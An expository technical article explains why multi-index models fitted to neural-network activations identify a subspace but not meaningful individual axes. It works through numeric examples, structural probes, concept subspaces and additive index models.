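# Rotational non-identifiability in multi-index models of neural networks: why a fitted subspace does not come with meaningful axes

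## Index models and how they are used to interpret networks

A multi-index model is a statistical model that predicts a quantity from many inputs, assuming that the quantity depends on them only through a few weighted sums. Statisticians have used such models for decades to make large regression problems small enough to plot and estimate. Researchers who study neural networks have since adopted them, because a network also computes weighted sums of many numbers, and a few of those sums might summarise what it has learned.

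In a multi-index model, data can usually determine the plane, or higher-dimensional flat space, that contains all the weighted sums that matter, but not the individual sums within it. This is called rotational non-identifiability. Someone who names the individual sums ("sentiment", say, or "formality") may therefore be naming a by-product of the fitting method.

### Directions, subspaces and projections

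A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers called the activation. In a large language model, this vector has thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the geometry.

Suppose the activation for an input is x = (2, 1, 3). A direction, or axis, is a vector of length one. The projection of x onto a direction w is the dot product w·x, a single number found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. This projection is 2 for w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3 for w₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8).

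These two directions are orthonormal, meaning that they are at right angles (their dot product is zero) and each has length one. The vectors a·w₁ + b·w₂ fill a plane through the origin. This plane is a two-dimensional subspace called the span of w₁ and w₂, and the pair is an orthonormal basis for it. The projection of x onto the subspace is the point of the plane closest to x, which is 2w₁ + 3w₂ = (2, 1.8, 2.4). The remainder, (0, −0.8, 0.6), is perpendicular to the plane and does not affect the output of a model that depends on x only through this projection.

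The same plane has other orthonormal bases, such as v₁ = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and v₂ = (−0.8, 0.36, 0.48). On these axes the coordinates of x are 3.6 and 0.2 instead of 2 and 3, but the point is the same, since 3.6v₁ + 0.2v₂ is again (2, 1.8, 2.4). An analyst using the old axes would report that this input has a fair amount of both properties, while one using the new axes would report a lot of one and almost none of the other.

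A projection matrix represents the plane without specifying a basis. It is P = WᵀW, where the rows of W are the basis directions. Both bases here give the same P, with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.36, 0.48) and (0, 0.48, 0.64).

### From one index to several

A single-index model has the form y = g(w·x) + noise, where the projection w·x is the index and g is the link function. Ordinary linear regression is the case g(t) = t (Nagler, Claeskens and Gijbels, 2025, *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models*). In general, g may be any curve, and the analyst may not know it.

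A multi-index model has the form y = g(Wx) + noise, where W has k rows and g takes k numbers. If the response is the product of the coordinates along w₁ and w₂, the input above has response 6. A single direction is not enough to determine this response, because inputs with a first coordinate of 2 can have any product. The index subspace is the span of the rows of W.

This definition still allows unnecessary rows. For example, a response that depends only on w₁·x also fits a two-index model with rows w₁ and w₂ if the link does not depend on its second argument, and w₂ can then be any vector. In *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, Bruna and Hsu (2025) exclude such rows by requiring the model to be written with as few rows as possible. They call that minimum number of rows the intrinsic dimension.

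*Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression* (Cook and Li, 2002) formalizes this idea with the central mean subspace. A subspace is a mean dimension-reduction subspace if the average response at x depends on x only through its projection onto that subspace. The whole space always qualifies. If the intersection of all such subspaces also qualifies, it is the central mean subspace. It is unique because it lies inside every other mean dimension-reduction subspace.

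That condition can fail. Let x be the shares of a household budget spent on food, rent and everything else, so that its three entries sum to one. Adding (1, 1, 1) to w then increases w·x by exactly 1 for every household, and shifting the link function cancels the increase. The line through w and the line through w + (1, 1, 1) are therefore both sufficient for prediction. Unless w is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), the two lines meet only at the origin, which can't be used for prediction. *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction for compositional data* (2025) proves that the classical central subspace, a close relative of the central mean subspace, does not exist for predictors that sum to one. Network activations can have the same problem. For example, standard layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so they sum to zero until the network rescales them.

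Outside such cases, mild conditions are enough for uniqueness. Cook and Li state that the central mean subspace exists and is unique when the inputs range over an open convex region. Portier and Delyon (2011), in *Test function*, weaken this to any density whose region of support has a boundary of zero volume. Their argument supposes that two subspaces both suffice. Projecting x onto either one then leaves the average response unchanged. Alternating between the two projections keeps it unchanged while the point converges to the projection of x onto the intersection, so the intersection suffices too. This argument requires the inputs to fill a small ball, so it does not apply to budget shares, which fill only a flat triangle.

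Nagler and colleagues regard the non-existence of a unique minimal sufficient subspace as a conceptual difficulty with little practical relevance, since there is always some sufficient subspace that an analyst can use. This seems right for prediction but less satisfactory for interpretation, because two analysts could report different minimal subspaces and both be correct.

The central mean subspace is easily confused with the central subspace. The central subspace is the smallest subspace that captures the whole distribution of the response, while the central mean subspace captures only its average. If one direction affects the average and another affects only the spread, the central subspace is a plane and the central mean subspace is a line. The two subspaces are the same for a 0/1 label, because the label's average is the probability of a 1, which determines its whole distribution.

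### Identifiable and well estimated

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data, under the model's assumptions, determines it. Suppose every observation equals a + b plus noise. With enough observations we can estimate the sum precisely, but no number of observations can tell us the value of a or b separately, so only the sum is identifiable.

Bruna and Hsu set up the multi-index model so that the central mean subspace exists, which makes it identifiable. With d inputs and r indices, they expect that estimating it to within an error of ε still takes on the order of dr/ε² samples, so halving the error takes about four times the data. This figure is for an idealised procedure that searches a fine grid of candidate subspaces for the most likely one and is generally too slow to run.

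A model can predict poorly and still yield the right subspace. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, show this for kernel ridge regression, a standard method for fitting smooth functions, on inputs whose d entries are all +1 or −1. If the target is a polynomial of degree four, accurate prediction takes a number of samples that grows like d⁴. But if the part of the target up to degree two already involves every relevant direction, the subspace can be recovered from the gradients of the fitted function with a number of samples that grows only slightly faster than d².

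None of this applies to the axes. If the distribution of the data does not determine them, more samples cannot identify them, and an estimate with small error bars can still reflect an arbitrary choice of axes.

### Fitting an index model to activations

Interpretability researchers use index models in two different ways. The more common one is probing, in which the analyst records a network's activations on many inputs, pairs each one with a response, and fits a model that predicts the response from the activation. The response may be a human label, such as whether a prompt is toxic, or one of the network's own outputs.

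*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses a simple version. Each prompt is labeled 1 if it contains a concept and 0 if not, and a logistic regression predicts the label from the activation h as σ(w·h), where σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. This is a single-index model with a link chosen in advance, and the vector w is a candidate for "the direction" of the concept.

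Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, allow for more than one direction because a concept may depend on a subspace of activation space. At every layer of a language model, they train a predictor of the concept label from the activation at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or piece of a word), using as few as 64 labelled prompts. They use the gradients of each fitted predictor to extract one or more unit-length "concept vectors". They then project the activations onto these vectors, concatenate the projections from all layers, and train a final predictor on the result. This final predictor serves as a link function, so the whole construction is a multi-index model of the activations stacked across layers.

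Their detectors did well, but the extra flexibility helped only modestly on some tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, their best combination reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for logistic regression at both stages. On the benchmark's general subset, the best combination reached 84.6% and logistic regression 81.8%, but linear regression at both stages reached 84.0%. The methods also differ in their link functions, so even a clear gap in accuracy would not show that a concept needs several directions.

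### The network itself as an index model

The other use needs no probe. The first layer of an ordinary feedforward network multiplies the input by a weight matrix, and the rest of the network computes a function of the result. The network is therefore a multi-index model of its inputs, with the first-layer weights as W and everything after them as g. This description is trivial if the weights span the whole input space, but informative if they span only a small subspace containing the directions that the target function depends on.

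In *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Xu and Yu (2025) argue that the title's claim holds provided the designer limits the rank of the first layer (the number of independent directions it can use). They began with a toy problem with ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. The response was (x₁ − 2x₂)³ plus a little noise, so the true subspace was a single line. They trained networks whose first layer could use at most q directions, for q from 1 to 10. In every case, the true direction lay almost entirely inside the span of those directions, with an absolute cosine near 1 between the true direction and its projection.

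That measurement is weaker evidence when q is large. Ten independent directions span the whole ten-dimensional space, so their span always contains the true direction, and five random directions already give a cosine of around 0.7. The leading eigenvector of the first-layer weights, roughly the direction they emphasise most, also lined up closely with the true direction, which is stronger evidence.

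Xu and Yu then prove a general version. They consider a network whose first layer is linear with d orthonormal directions, where d is the true dimension, and whose remaining layers are large enough. When the network achieves the smallest possible expected squared error, its first layer spans exactly the central mean subspace, and the fitted span converges to this subspace as the sample grows. The theorem assumes that d is known. It also assumes "sharpness", meaning that any wrong subspace increases the prediction error by a definite amount. This rules out cases such as a constant response, where every subspace predicts equally well.

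To score their simulations, Xu and Yu measured the size of the difference between the projection matrices of the fitted and true subspaces. They state that the true matrix of directions is not identifiable, since the later layers can compensate for a rotation of the first. Comparing vectors would therefore penalise perfect fits. In the three-dimensional example above, w₁ and v₁ have a cosine of only 0.6, even though the two projection matrices are identical. The distance in Xu and Yu's convergence theorem accounts for rotation differently, by taking the minimum over all rotations of the fitted directions.

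By this score the networks often did very well. With three true directions among six inputs, their average error over 100 repetitions fell from 0.639 at 200 samples to 0.075 at 1,000 samples, where the best of five classical methods still had an error of 0.554. (Two random subspaces of that size would score about 1.7, and two at right angles would score the maximum, about 2.4.) But on a two-direction problem with heavy noise, the network's error was 1.197, against 0.367 for a classical method called sliced average variance estimation.

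The one real data set provides weak support for low-dimensional structure. Xu and Yu predicted the next day's temperatures in Seoul from 21 weather variables and chose d by cross-validation. The rank-limited network had a lower test error than an unrestricted one (0.602 against 0.774), but the chosen d averaged 19.6, only slightly below the original 21 dimensions.

Their theorems also concern the best-fitting network and don't establish whether training finds it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly address this in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*. They prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network, one layer at a time and with no cap on rank, recovers the span of the hidden directions from a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of input variables, which is close to the minimum any method needs. The proof assumes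 that the inputs are Gaussian, that the link is polynomial, and that every hidden direction is detectable from second-order statistics of the data.

There are good theoretical reasons, and some experimental evidence, to think that a network's first layer can find the right subspace. In the simulation by Xu and Yu with the most directions, the response was a sum of eight terms, each a function of one input alone, so each true direction could be named after its input. The network's average error was 0.140 on a scale that runs to 2. But a network whose first layer had eight directions, each with weights of equal size on all eight inputs, could have had the same error. Someone trying to interpret that network's third direction would have the right subspace but might find nothing to name. Naming the axes therefore needs some justification beyond having found the subspace.

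## Why the data fix the subspace but not its axes

An index model's axes are not determined because its link function is unrestricted and can compensate for any rotation of them. Let R be a rotation, meaning a k-by-k matrix with RᵀR = I (this includes reflections). Suppose a model predicts g(Wx), where W holds its directions. If we replace W with RW and g with g′(z) = g(Rᵀz), the new prediction is g′(RWx) = g(RᵀRWx) = g(Wx), which equals the old prediction for every input x.

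Take again the input (2, 1, 3), with coordinates 2 and 3 on the axes w₁ and w₂, and 3.6 and 0.2 on v₁ and v₂. If the response is the product of the first pair, it is 6. The rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) turns the first basis into the second, so the new link function turns the coordinates back and then multiplies them:

g′(z₁, z₂) = (0.6z₁ − 0.8z₂)(0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂) = 0.48z₁² − 0.28z₁z₂ − 0.48z₂²

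At (3.6, 0.2) this is again 6.

With the same noise added, the two models assign the same probability to every data set, so even held-out data cannot distinguish them. Preferring smooth or low-degree link functions doesn't help either, because rotating a function changes neither its smoothness nor its polynomial degree. Identifying the axes requires an assumption about g that rules out some of its rotated versions, such as the assumption that g is a sum of one-variable functions.

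### How much freedom there is

With a single index, the only rotations are multiplication by 1 and by −1. Li and Lin (2025), in *Supporting Evidence for the Adaptive Feature Program Across Diverse Models*, point out that flipping the sign of w and adjusting the link function leaves the predicted function unchanged. If w can have any length, its scale is free as well, since doubling w and halving the link function's argument cancel out. Neither freedom matters much for interpretation, because the line through w stays the same. Someone who has fitted a toxicity probe only needs to check which direction along the line indicates toxicity.

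With two indices, the basis can rotate through any angle, so any unit vector in the plane can serve as the first axis. A k-dimensional subspace leaves k(k−1)/2 angles free, which is one angle for a plane, three for three dimensions and 45 for ten.

Even this count assumes, by convention, that the axes are orthonormal. For any invertible matrix A, the directions AW with the link function g(A⁻¹z) give the same predictions. In the example, w₁ and w₁ + w₂ are not at right angles, but they span the same plane as w₁ and w₂. The input's inner products with them are 2 and 5, and the response is still 2 × (5 − 2) = 6. Cook and Li accordingly allow any basis in their definition of the central subspace.

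Requiring orthogonal axes also means choosing the coordinates in which they are orthogonal. Cook and Li mostly work with standardized predictors, which are linearly transformed to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two directions that are orthogonal for the standardized predictors are generally not orthogonal after conversion back to the original ones.

### A gate or a difference of energies

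Rotation can also change what kind of computation a model appears to perform. Consider an input with just two entries, x₁ and x₂, and the response x₁x₂. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Then u + v = √2·x₁ and u − v = √2·x₂, so

x₁x₂ = (u + v)(u − v)/2 = (u² − v²)/2.

For the input (2, 3), u² is 12.5 and v² is 0.5, and half the difference is 6.

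On the original axes, x₂ gates the effect of x₁. When x₂ is zero, x₁ has no effect, and when x₂ is negative, raising x₁ lowers the response. On the rotated axes, the response is a difference of two squared projections, commonly called energies, and the effect of changing u does not depend on v. An analyst would therefore report two features that interact in the first basis and two that do not in the second. Both descriptions are exact, so comparing how well they fit can't decide between them.

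If the axes turn by an angle θ, the response becomes ½ sin 2θ (z₁² − z₂²) + cos 2θ z₁z₂. The cross term disappears at 45 degrees and the squares disappear at 0 and 90 degrees. An estimator that stopped at 20 degrees would return a formula with both squares and a cross term, which might look like a more complicated mechanism.

### Link functions that compensate and link functions that don't need to

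In the product example, the link function has to change when the axes rotate, so knowing the link function would help identify the axes. If we knew that the response was the product of two orthonormal coordinates, only the original pair would fit, apart from swapping the two axes or flipping both signs. But knowing that the response was half the difference of two squares would identify u and v just as well.

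Both choices of axes match distinctive lines on the response surface. The surface is zero along the x₁ and x₂ axes, and it rises and falls most steeply along the diagonals. We can identify all four lines from the data, but the data don't determine which of them should be called features.

Now suppose the response is the squared length of the projection, |Wx|² = z₁² + z₂². Rotations preserve length, so |RWx|² = |Wx|² and the link function g is unchanged. Its contours are circles, so it doesn't distinguish any direction in the plane from another. Even if we knew g exactly, every rotation of the basis would fit equally well, and any reason to prefer one would have to come from elsewhere, such as a second response or the network's weights.

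W is "identified only up to rotation" both when g compensates for the rotation and when g is itself rotation-invariant, so the two cases are easy to confuse. Li and Lin describe the first case. Then, to make their proofs manageable, they assume that the true g is rotation-invariant and restrict the fitted link function in the same way. Under that assumption there are no true axes to find, so their theorem that gradient descent learns the multi-index model is about the subspace.

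Their measure of alignment reflects this. They compute the dot products between learned and true directions and check whether the singular values of the resulting matrix (the factors by which it stretches space) are close to one. For the bases w₁, w₂ and v₁, v₂ above, every dot product is 0.6 or 0.8 in size, but both singular values are exactly one, so the alignment counts as perfect.

### What depends on the basis

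The table compares the two descriptions of x₁x₂. The rows on averages and variance assume that x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, which means u and v are too.

| Quantity | Axes x₁ and x₂ | Axes u and v |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of the input (2, 3) | 2 and 3 | 3.54 and −0.71 |
| Average response given the first coordinate | 0 everywhere | (u² − 1)/2, a U shape |
| Average response given the second coordinate | 0 everywhere | (1 − v²)/2, an upside-down U |
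| Variance each coordinate explains alone | 0% and 0% | 50% and 50% |
| Response at (2, 3) with the first coordinate set to zero | 0 | −0.25 |
| Response at (2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Squared length of the projection | 13 | 13 |
| Response at (2, 3) with both coordinates set to zero | 0 | 0 |

The differences in the first five rows are large enough to change an analyst's conclusions. Plots of the response against x₁ and x₂ separately would be flat, so neither would seem to matter, while plots against u and v would show two clear curves. A ranking of axes by the variance they explain would change for the same reason.

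The labels also change with the basis. Suppose x₁ measures how formal a text is and x₂ how positive. The texts with the highest u would be both formal and positive, perhaps congratulatory speeches, and those with the highest v would be formal and negative, perhaps official warnings. The analyst could find sensible labels for the axes in either basis.

The last three rows depend only on the projection Px, which is the same in every basis. Removing the whole subspace replaces x by x − Px, which involves no axes. Swapping the whole projection between two inputs involves no axes either, but removing a single axis depends on the basis.

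Plotting the response against all the coordinates at once, as Cook and Li recommend, also avoids most of the problem. With two indices, this gives a surface over a plane, and choosing a different orthonormal basis only rotates or reflects the plot.

### The structural probe

Interpretability researchers have used a tool with this freedom, the structural probe, since 2019. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether the activations of two early language models, ELMo and BERT, encode the grammatical structure of a sentence. Linguists draw this structure as a parse tree, which links each word to the words that depend on it. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from Hewitt's explanatory post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*,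 "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links from "was" even though the two words are adjacent in the sentence.

The probe is a matrix B. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for two words, the predicted tree distance is the squared length |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|², and training adjusts B to bring these predictions close to the true distances. The prediction equals (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀBᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ), so it depends on B only through BᵀB. Replacing B by RB, where R is a rotation, gives BᵀRᵀRB = BᵀB and leaves every predicted distance the same. Hewitt and Manning also trained a version that predicts a word's depth in the tree as |Bh|², which is a multi-index model whose link function is the squared length. In both versions the link function is rotation-invariant, so rotating B leaves the predictions the same without any change to the link function.

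The freedom would remain even if the network encoded trees perfectly. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) proves that any tree can be laid out in space so that squared distances equal tree distances, by giving each link its own unit-length direction at right angles to the rest. For three words in a chain, put the first at the origin, the second at e₁ and the third at e₁ + e₂. The squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, which match the tree distances, and any other orthonormal pair in place of e₁ and e₂ gives the same values.

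Hewitt and Manning had good evidence for a syntactic subspace, but none of it was evidence about any individual row of B. On standard English test sentences, trees rebuilt from the predicted distances had 82.5% of their links right for the best layer of BERT-large, compared with 59.8% for a baseline that put word vectors through an untrained network and 48.9% for linking each word to the next. Allowing B more than 64 or 128 rows brought no further gain, although the activations had 768 or 1,024 entries.

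The probe determines slightly more than a subspace, because B can stretch some directions more than others. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, separate the two effects by writing B = UDVᵀ, where Vᵀ rotates the activation, D stretches it along each axis and U rotates the result. U cancels from every distance and depth. If the amounts of stretching are all different, BᵀB fixes the directions in V up to sign. If two amounts are equal, the corresponding axes can rotate freely. The rows of an ordinary trained B also depend on U, which the training objective does not constrain, so any meaning read into those rows partly reflects an arbitrary rotation.

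Limisiewicz and Mareček then trained probes without U on BERT-large, and the results barely changed. The rank correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.842, against 0.843 for the ordinary probe, and for depths it was 0.858 against 0.856. Also removing the other rotation, so that the probe could only rescale BERT's own coordinates, lowered the correlations to 0.513 for distances and 0.459 for depths.

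Much of the later work with the probe does not depend on the choice of basis. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) trained a separate probe for each of eleven languages and treated the rows of each probe's matrix B as a basis for a "syntactic subspace". They compared the languages using principal angles, which measure how far apart two subspaces are regardless of their bases. When two languages had closer subspaces, a probe trained on one tended to rebuild the other's trees more accurately (the average rank correlation was 0.78).

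For each word, they also plotted the difference between its projected vector and that of the word it depends on. These differences formed clusters that largely matched grammatical relations such as subject and object, although the probe had not been trained on those labels. They judged the match by eye. The clusters do not depend on the choice of axes either, because the plotting method, t-SNE, works from the distances between points.

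However, the distances cannot supply a "subject axis". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes that they are designed to represent whether a grammatical relation is present, but not its type or direction, and it develops a different probe to represent all three. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still applies the original structural probes to BERT and four other models, including GPT-J.

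### Concept subspaces in in-context learning

More recent work builds the freedom to rotate the axes into its definitions. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) models it with a family of linear tasks. In task t, the response is wₜ·x plus noise, where wₜ = Uβₜ. The r orthonormal columns of U span a "concept subspace" that all tasks share, and βₜ is a list of r numbers specific to the task.

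The subspace is called "identifiable up to rotation" if every alternative to U that gives the same predictions in every task has the same span as U. The alternatives are then UR with coefficients Rᵀβₜ, where R is an orthogonal matrix, and URRᵀβₜ = Uβₜ. Here the coefficients compensate for the rotation, as the link function did in the product example.

Their proof of identifiability starts from the average of x times y within one task, which is ΛUβₜ, where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Multiplying by Λ⁻¹ gives Uβₜ, the task's direction. If the tasks' coefficients span all r dimensions, these directions span the concept subspace. The method would fail on data pooled from all tasks, because the model's coefficients come from a distribution centred on zero and the average would vanish.

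Each task's direction is therefore identifiable, but there is no reason to choose any particular set of r tasks as the axes. Adding more tasks would not help, because the model draws the coefficients from a standard Gaussian distribution, which is unchanged by rotation. Real tasks might instead cluster along a few lines, which would be a reason to use those lines as axes.

Tang and colleagues looked for such a subspace in Llama-3-8B, using 34 factual relations such as country to capital. They estimated it from the covariance between late-layer activations and vectors representing the correct answers, and kept 73 of 4,096 dimensions. Then they took prompts whose examples had been scrambled and replaced the activation h with h + P(h′ − h), where P projects onto the subspace and h′ is the activation from the intact prompt. This raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%, compared with 66.0% for intact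 prompts. Replacing the other 4,023 dimensions instead left accuracy at 40.0%.

The intervention uses only P, so these accuracies give no reason to interpret the 73 directions one at a time, even though the estimation method returns them in a definite order. An orthonormal basis of a 73-dimensional subspace has 2,628 free angles, and changing any of them would leave the accuracies exactly the same.

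The evidence that this subspace matters is fairly strong. In a related test, replacing activations within the learned subspace with those from a prompt for a different relation switched the model's answer to that relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of equal size. The remaining dimensions also matter. When Tang and colleagues took the changes caused by the examples and added only the part outside the subspace to a prompt without examples, accuracy was 39% with one example and 58% with twelve.

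## When the shape of the response fixes individual directions

Individual directions can become identifiable when the link function is restricted so that it cannot compensate for every rotation. The usual restriction is to a sum of one-variable functions, which gives the additive index model, y = g₁(w₁·x) + … + g_k(w_k·x) + noise. Statisticians also call this projection pursuit regression. Each term is a ridge function, meaning that it depends on x only through a single projection.

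The response x₁³ + x₂³ is additive on the original axes. In the 45-degree coordinates u and v of the product example, it becomes (u³ + 3uv²)/√2, which is not additive because no function of u plus a function of v can reproduce the term 3uv².

### Why the directions are usually unique

Suppose two additive models agree everywhere, so that g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) = h₁(a·x) + h₂(b·x), and no two of the four directions are parallel. Moving x a small step perpendicular to a leaves h₁(a·x) unchanged, so subtracting the original equation from the one at the new point removes h₁. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states this as a lemma, along with a second lemma that the step can be chosen to change any one of the other projections.

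Two more subtractions remove h₂ and g₂, leaving a third difference of g₁ that must be zero for every starting point and step size. Among continuous functions, only polynomials of degree two or less have that property. The same argument applies to the other three functions, so two additive models with four different directions can agree only if every term has degree two or less. If the models share one direction, two subtractions are enough, and the terms along the directions they don't share must have degree one or less.

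*Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) gives the general rule, due to Allan Pinkus. When a function is a sum of ridge functions in k known directions, no two of them parallel, the ridge functions are unique up to polynomials of degree k − 2. Two models with three terms each can involve six directions in total, so this rule alone would allow their terms to differ by polynomials of degree four.

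Yuan (2011), in *On the Identifiability of Additive Index Models*, avoids this problem by requiring the directions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The model is then identifiable if at most one ridge function is quadratic. With several quadratic terms, the non-quadratic functions and their directions are still identifiable, but the quadratic ones are not. Even for identifiable terms, the order of the terms and the sign of each direction are arbitrary.

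Lin and Kulasekera (2007), in *Identifiability of single-index models and additive-index models*, proved identifiability for single-index models assuming only that the regression function is continuous, not that it is smooth, and extended the discussion to additive-index models. Continuity allows kinks, such as the one in the ReLU function max(0, z) that many neural networks use.

Linear independence is a necessary part of Yuan's condition. For three directions 60 degrees apart in a plane, the fourth powers of the projections of a point x in that plane add up to 9/8 |x|⁴, which depends only on the length of x. Rotating all three directions together therefore leaves the response unchanged, even though it is additive and none of its terms is quadratic.

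### Linear and quadratic terms

Moving slope into a linear term from another term can change its direction without changing the overall function. For example, x₁³ + x₂ = (x₁³ − x₁) + (x₁ + x₂), so the linear term's direction could be the x₂ axis or the diagonal. *Generalised additive and index models with shape constraints* (2014) therefore allows at most one linear term and requires its direction to be orthogonal to all the others, which selects the x₂ axis in this example. It also allows at most one quadratic term.

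Quadratic terms leave more freedom. The product x₁x₂ was a difference of two squares on the 45-degree axes, but that is only one of infinitely many such forms:

x₁x₂ = [(a·x₁ + x₂/a)² − (a·x₁ − x₂/a)²]/4 for every a > 0.

For the input (2, 3) and a = 2, the two squares are 30.25 and 6.25, and a quarter of their difference is 6, which equals x₁x₂. The directions are 14 degrees either side of the x₁ axis, and a larger a brings them closer. Their dot product before rescaling is a² − 1/a², which is zero only when a = 1. An analyst who reports the 45-degree axes as *the* two features has therefore required the axes to be orthogonal, a requirement that doesn't come from the data. For the squared length x₁² + x₂², even requiring orthogonality doesn't determine the axes.

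Ju, Park and Tarpey (2024), in *Projection-pursuit Bayesian regression for symmetric matrix predictors*, found the same problem in a model that predicts cognitive scores from brain connectivity. Their input is a symmetric matrix M, and each index has the form γᵀMγ. If two of the ridge functions are linear, their sum depends only on the matrix a₁γ₁γ₁ᵀ + a₂γ₂γ₂ᵀ, and the eigenvectors of that matrix give the same predictions as γ₁ and γ₂. When M = xxᵀ, the index is (γ·x)², so this is the quadratic exception again. They note that requiring orthogonal directions could restore identifiability, but they don't require it because they want to keep the model flexible. In their experience, the model still predicts well with several linear terms.

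### Data that can reveal the directions

These theorems assume that the analyst knows the response over a full region of inputs. If an experimenter instead varies one input at a time and keeps the others at zero, the responses (x₁ + x₂)³ and x₁³ + x₂³ are indistinguishable, because they agree whenever either input is zero. Yet the first has one direction, the diagonal, and the second has two, the coordinate axes. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies data of this kind and notes that ordinary variation in the inputs cannot identify the directions. Its model instead includes noise inside the ridge functions and uses the whole distribution of responses.

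Even with suitable inputs, finding the directions may take a lot of data. Peng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Efficient First-Order Methods for Estimating Generalized Additive Index Models*, simulated counts that depended on two directions, 45 degrees apart, among four inputs. They measured the average squared distance between the estimated and true unit vectors, using the order and signs that made it smallest. In the easier of two settings, this distance was 0.423 with 400 samples, 0.051 with 2,000 and 0.004 with 10,000. If both directions were off by the same angle, that angle would be about 38, 13 and 4 degrees, respectively.

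In the harder setting, standard gradient descent still had an error of 0.333 at 2,000 samples. The standard deviation across 1,000 trials was 0.464, so the error varied greatly from one data set to the next.

### Which parts of the response break the symmetry

When the inputs are independent standard normal variables, Hermite polynomials separate the parts of the response that reveal the axes from the parts that don't. The first four are

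- h₁(z) = z
- h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2
- h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6
- h₄(z) = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24

When z is standard normal, any function of z with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials. The product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero.

Consider an additive response that applies the same function φ to each of P orthonormal projections z₁, …, z_P. If φ = h₂, the response is

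h₂(z₁) + … + h₂(z_P) = (|z|² − P)/√2.

This is the squared length of the projection, up to constants, so it identifies the subspace and nothing more. A fourth-order term is different. In two dimensions, with z at distance r from the origin and angle θ from the first axis,

z₁⁴ + z₂⁴ = r⁴(3 + cos 4θ)/4.

On the unit circle, this is 1 on the axes and ½ on the diagonals. The other parts of h₄ add up to a function of r alone, so they don't affect the pattern. The four peaks identify both axes up to order and sign. Adding any multiple of h₂ doesn't move them.

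### Learning the subspace first and the directions second

*Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (Ren and Lee, 2025) proves that a neural network can learn such directions efficiently. The response is the sum just described, with d Gaussian inputs and a φ whose first term is h₂ and whose next term has order L, where L is at least three. Each neuron in the two-layer network applies φ to one projection of the input, so the network does not have to learn φ. Training uses each sample once and rotates each neuron's unit weight vector to increase the correlation between that neuron's output and the response.

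At random initialization, only about P/d of a neuron's squared length lies in the target subspace. The second-order part dominates at first and makes every coordinate within the subspace grow at the same rate. The neuron therefore rotates toward the subspace while the ratios between those coordinates stay almost constant.

The higher-order part dominates in the second stage. It makes larger coordinates grow faster than smaller ones, so the coordinate that is largest early on outgrows the rest until the neuron points along a single true direction. Which coordinate is largest varies between neurons, and with enough neurons, every true direction has at least one neuron aligned with it. A final regression then sets the weights on the neurons' outputs.

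For example, suppose P = 2 and a neuron starts at (0.03, 0.02) in the subspace. With h₂ alone, the ratio of its coordinates never changes, so it stops at (0.83, 0.55), in the same direction as its random start. With a fourth-order term as well, it continues to (1, 0). The random start still determines which axis the neuron reaches, but it doesn't affect where the axes are.

The whole procedure needs on the order of d·P^(L−1) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier guarantees for responses without a second-order part required on the order of P·d^(L−1). For L = 4, d = 1,000 and P = 10, these expressions give one million and ten billion. The first is smaller because the hard search for individual directions takes place inside a small subspace that the network has already found.

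The proof requires the directions to be orthogonal and equally strong. If one direction has a stronger effect than the rest, Ren and Lee expect the second-order part to pull every neuron towards that direction under this training rule.

By contrast, Bietti, Bruna and Pillaud-Vivien (2023), in *On Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, leave the link function unrestricted and refit it after every small change to the directions W. The remaining error then depends on W only through its projection matrix, so every basis of a given subspace gives the same error. Training finds the correct subspace from almost any starting point, but this does not identify individual axes within it. When they fixed the link function at its true form, which can only add information about the axes, they found responses for which training got stuck at a wrong answer with high probability. Latourelle-Vigeant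 and Misiakiewicz (2026), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis*, also take the subspace as the target for general link functions, even though they assume the link function is known.

### Identifiable directions that training can miss

Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2025), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, analyse where each neuron ends up with unlimited data. The response is again a sum of one function applied to k projections, and each neuron moves independently of the others. If the true directions are orthogonal and the function has a component of order three or more, a neuron converges to whichever true direction was nearest at the start. The proof shows that the gap between the neuron's alignment with that direction and its alignment with the others never shrinks. With h₂ alone, every unit vector in the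 subspace is an equally good endpoint.

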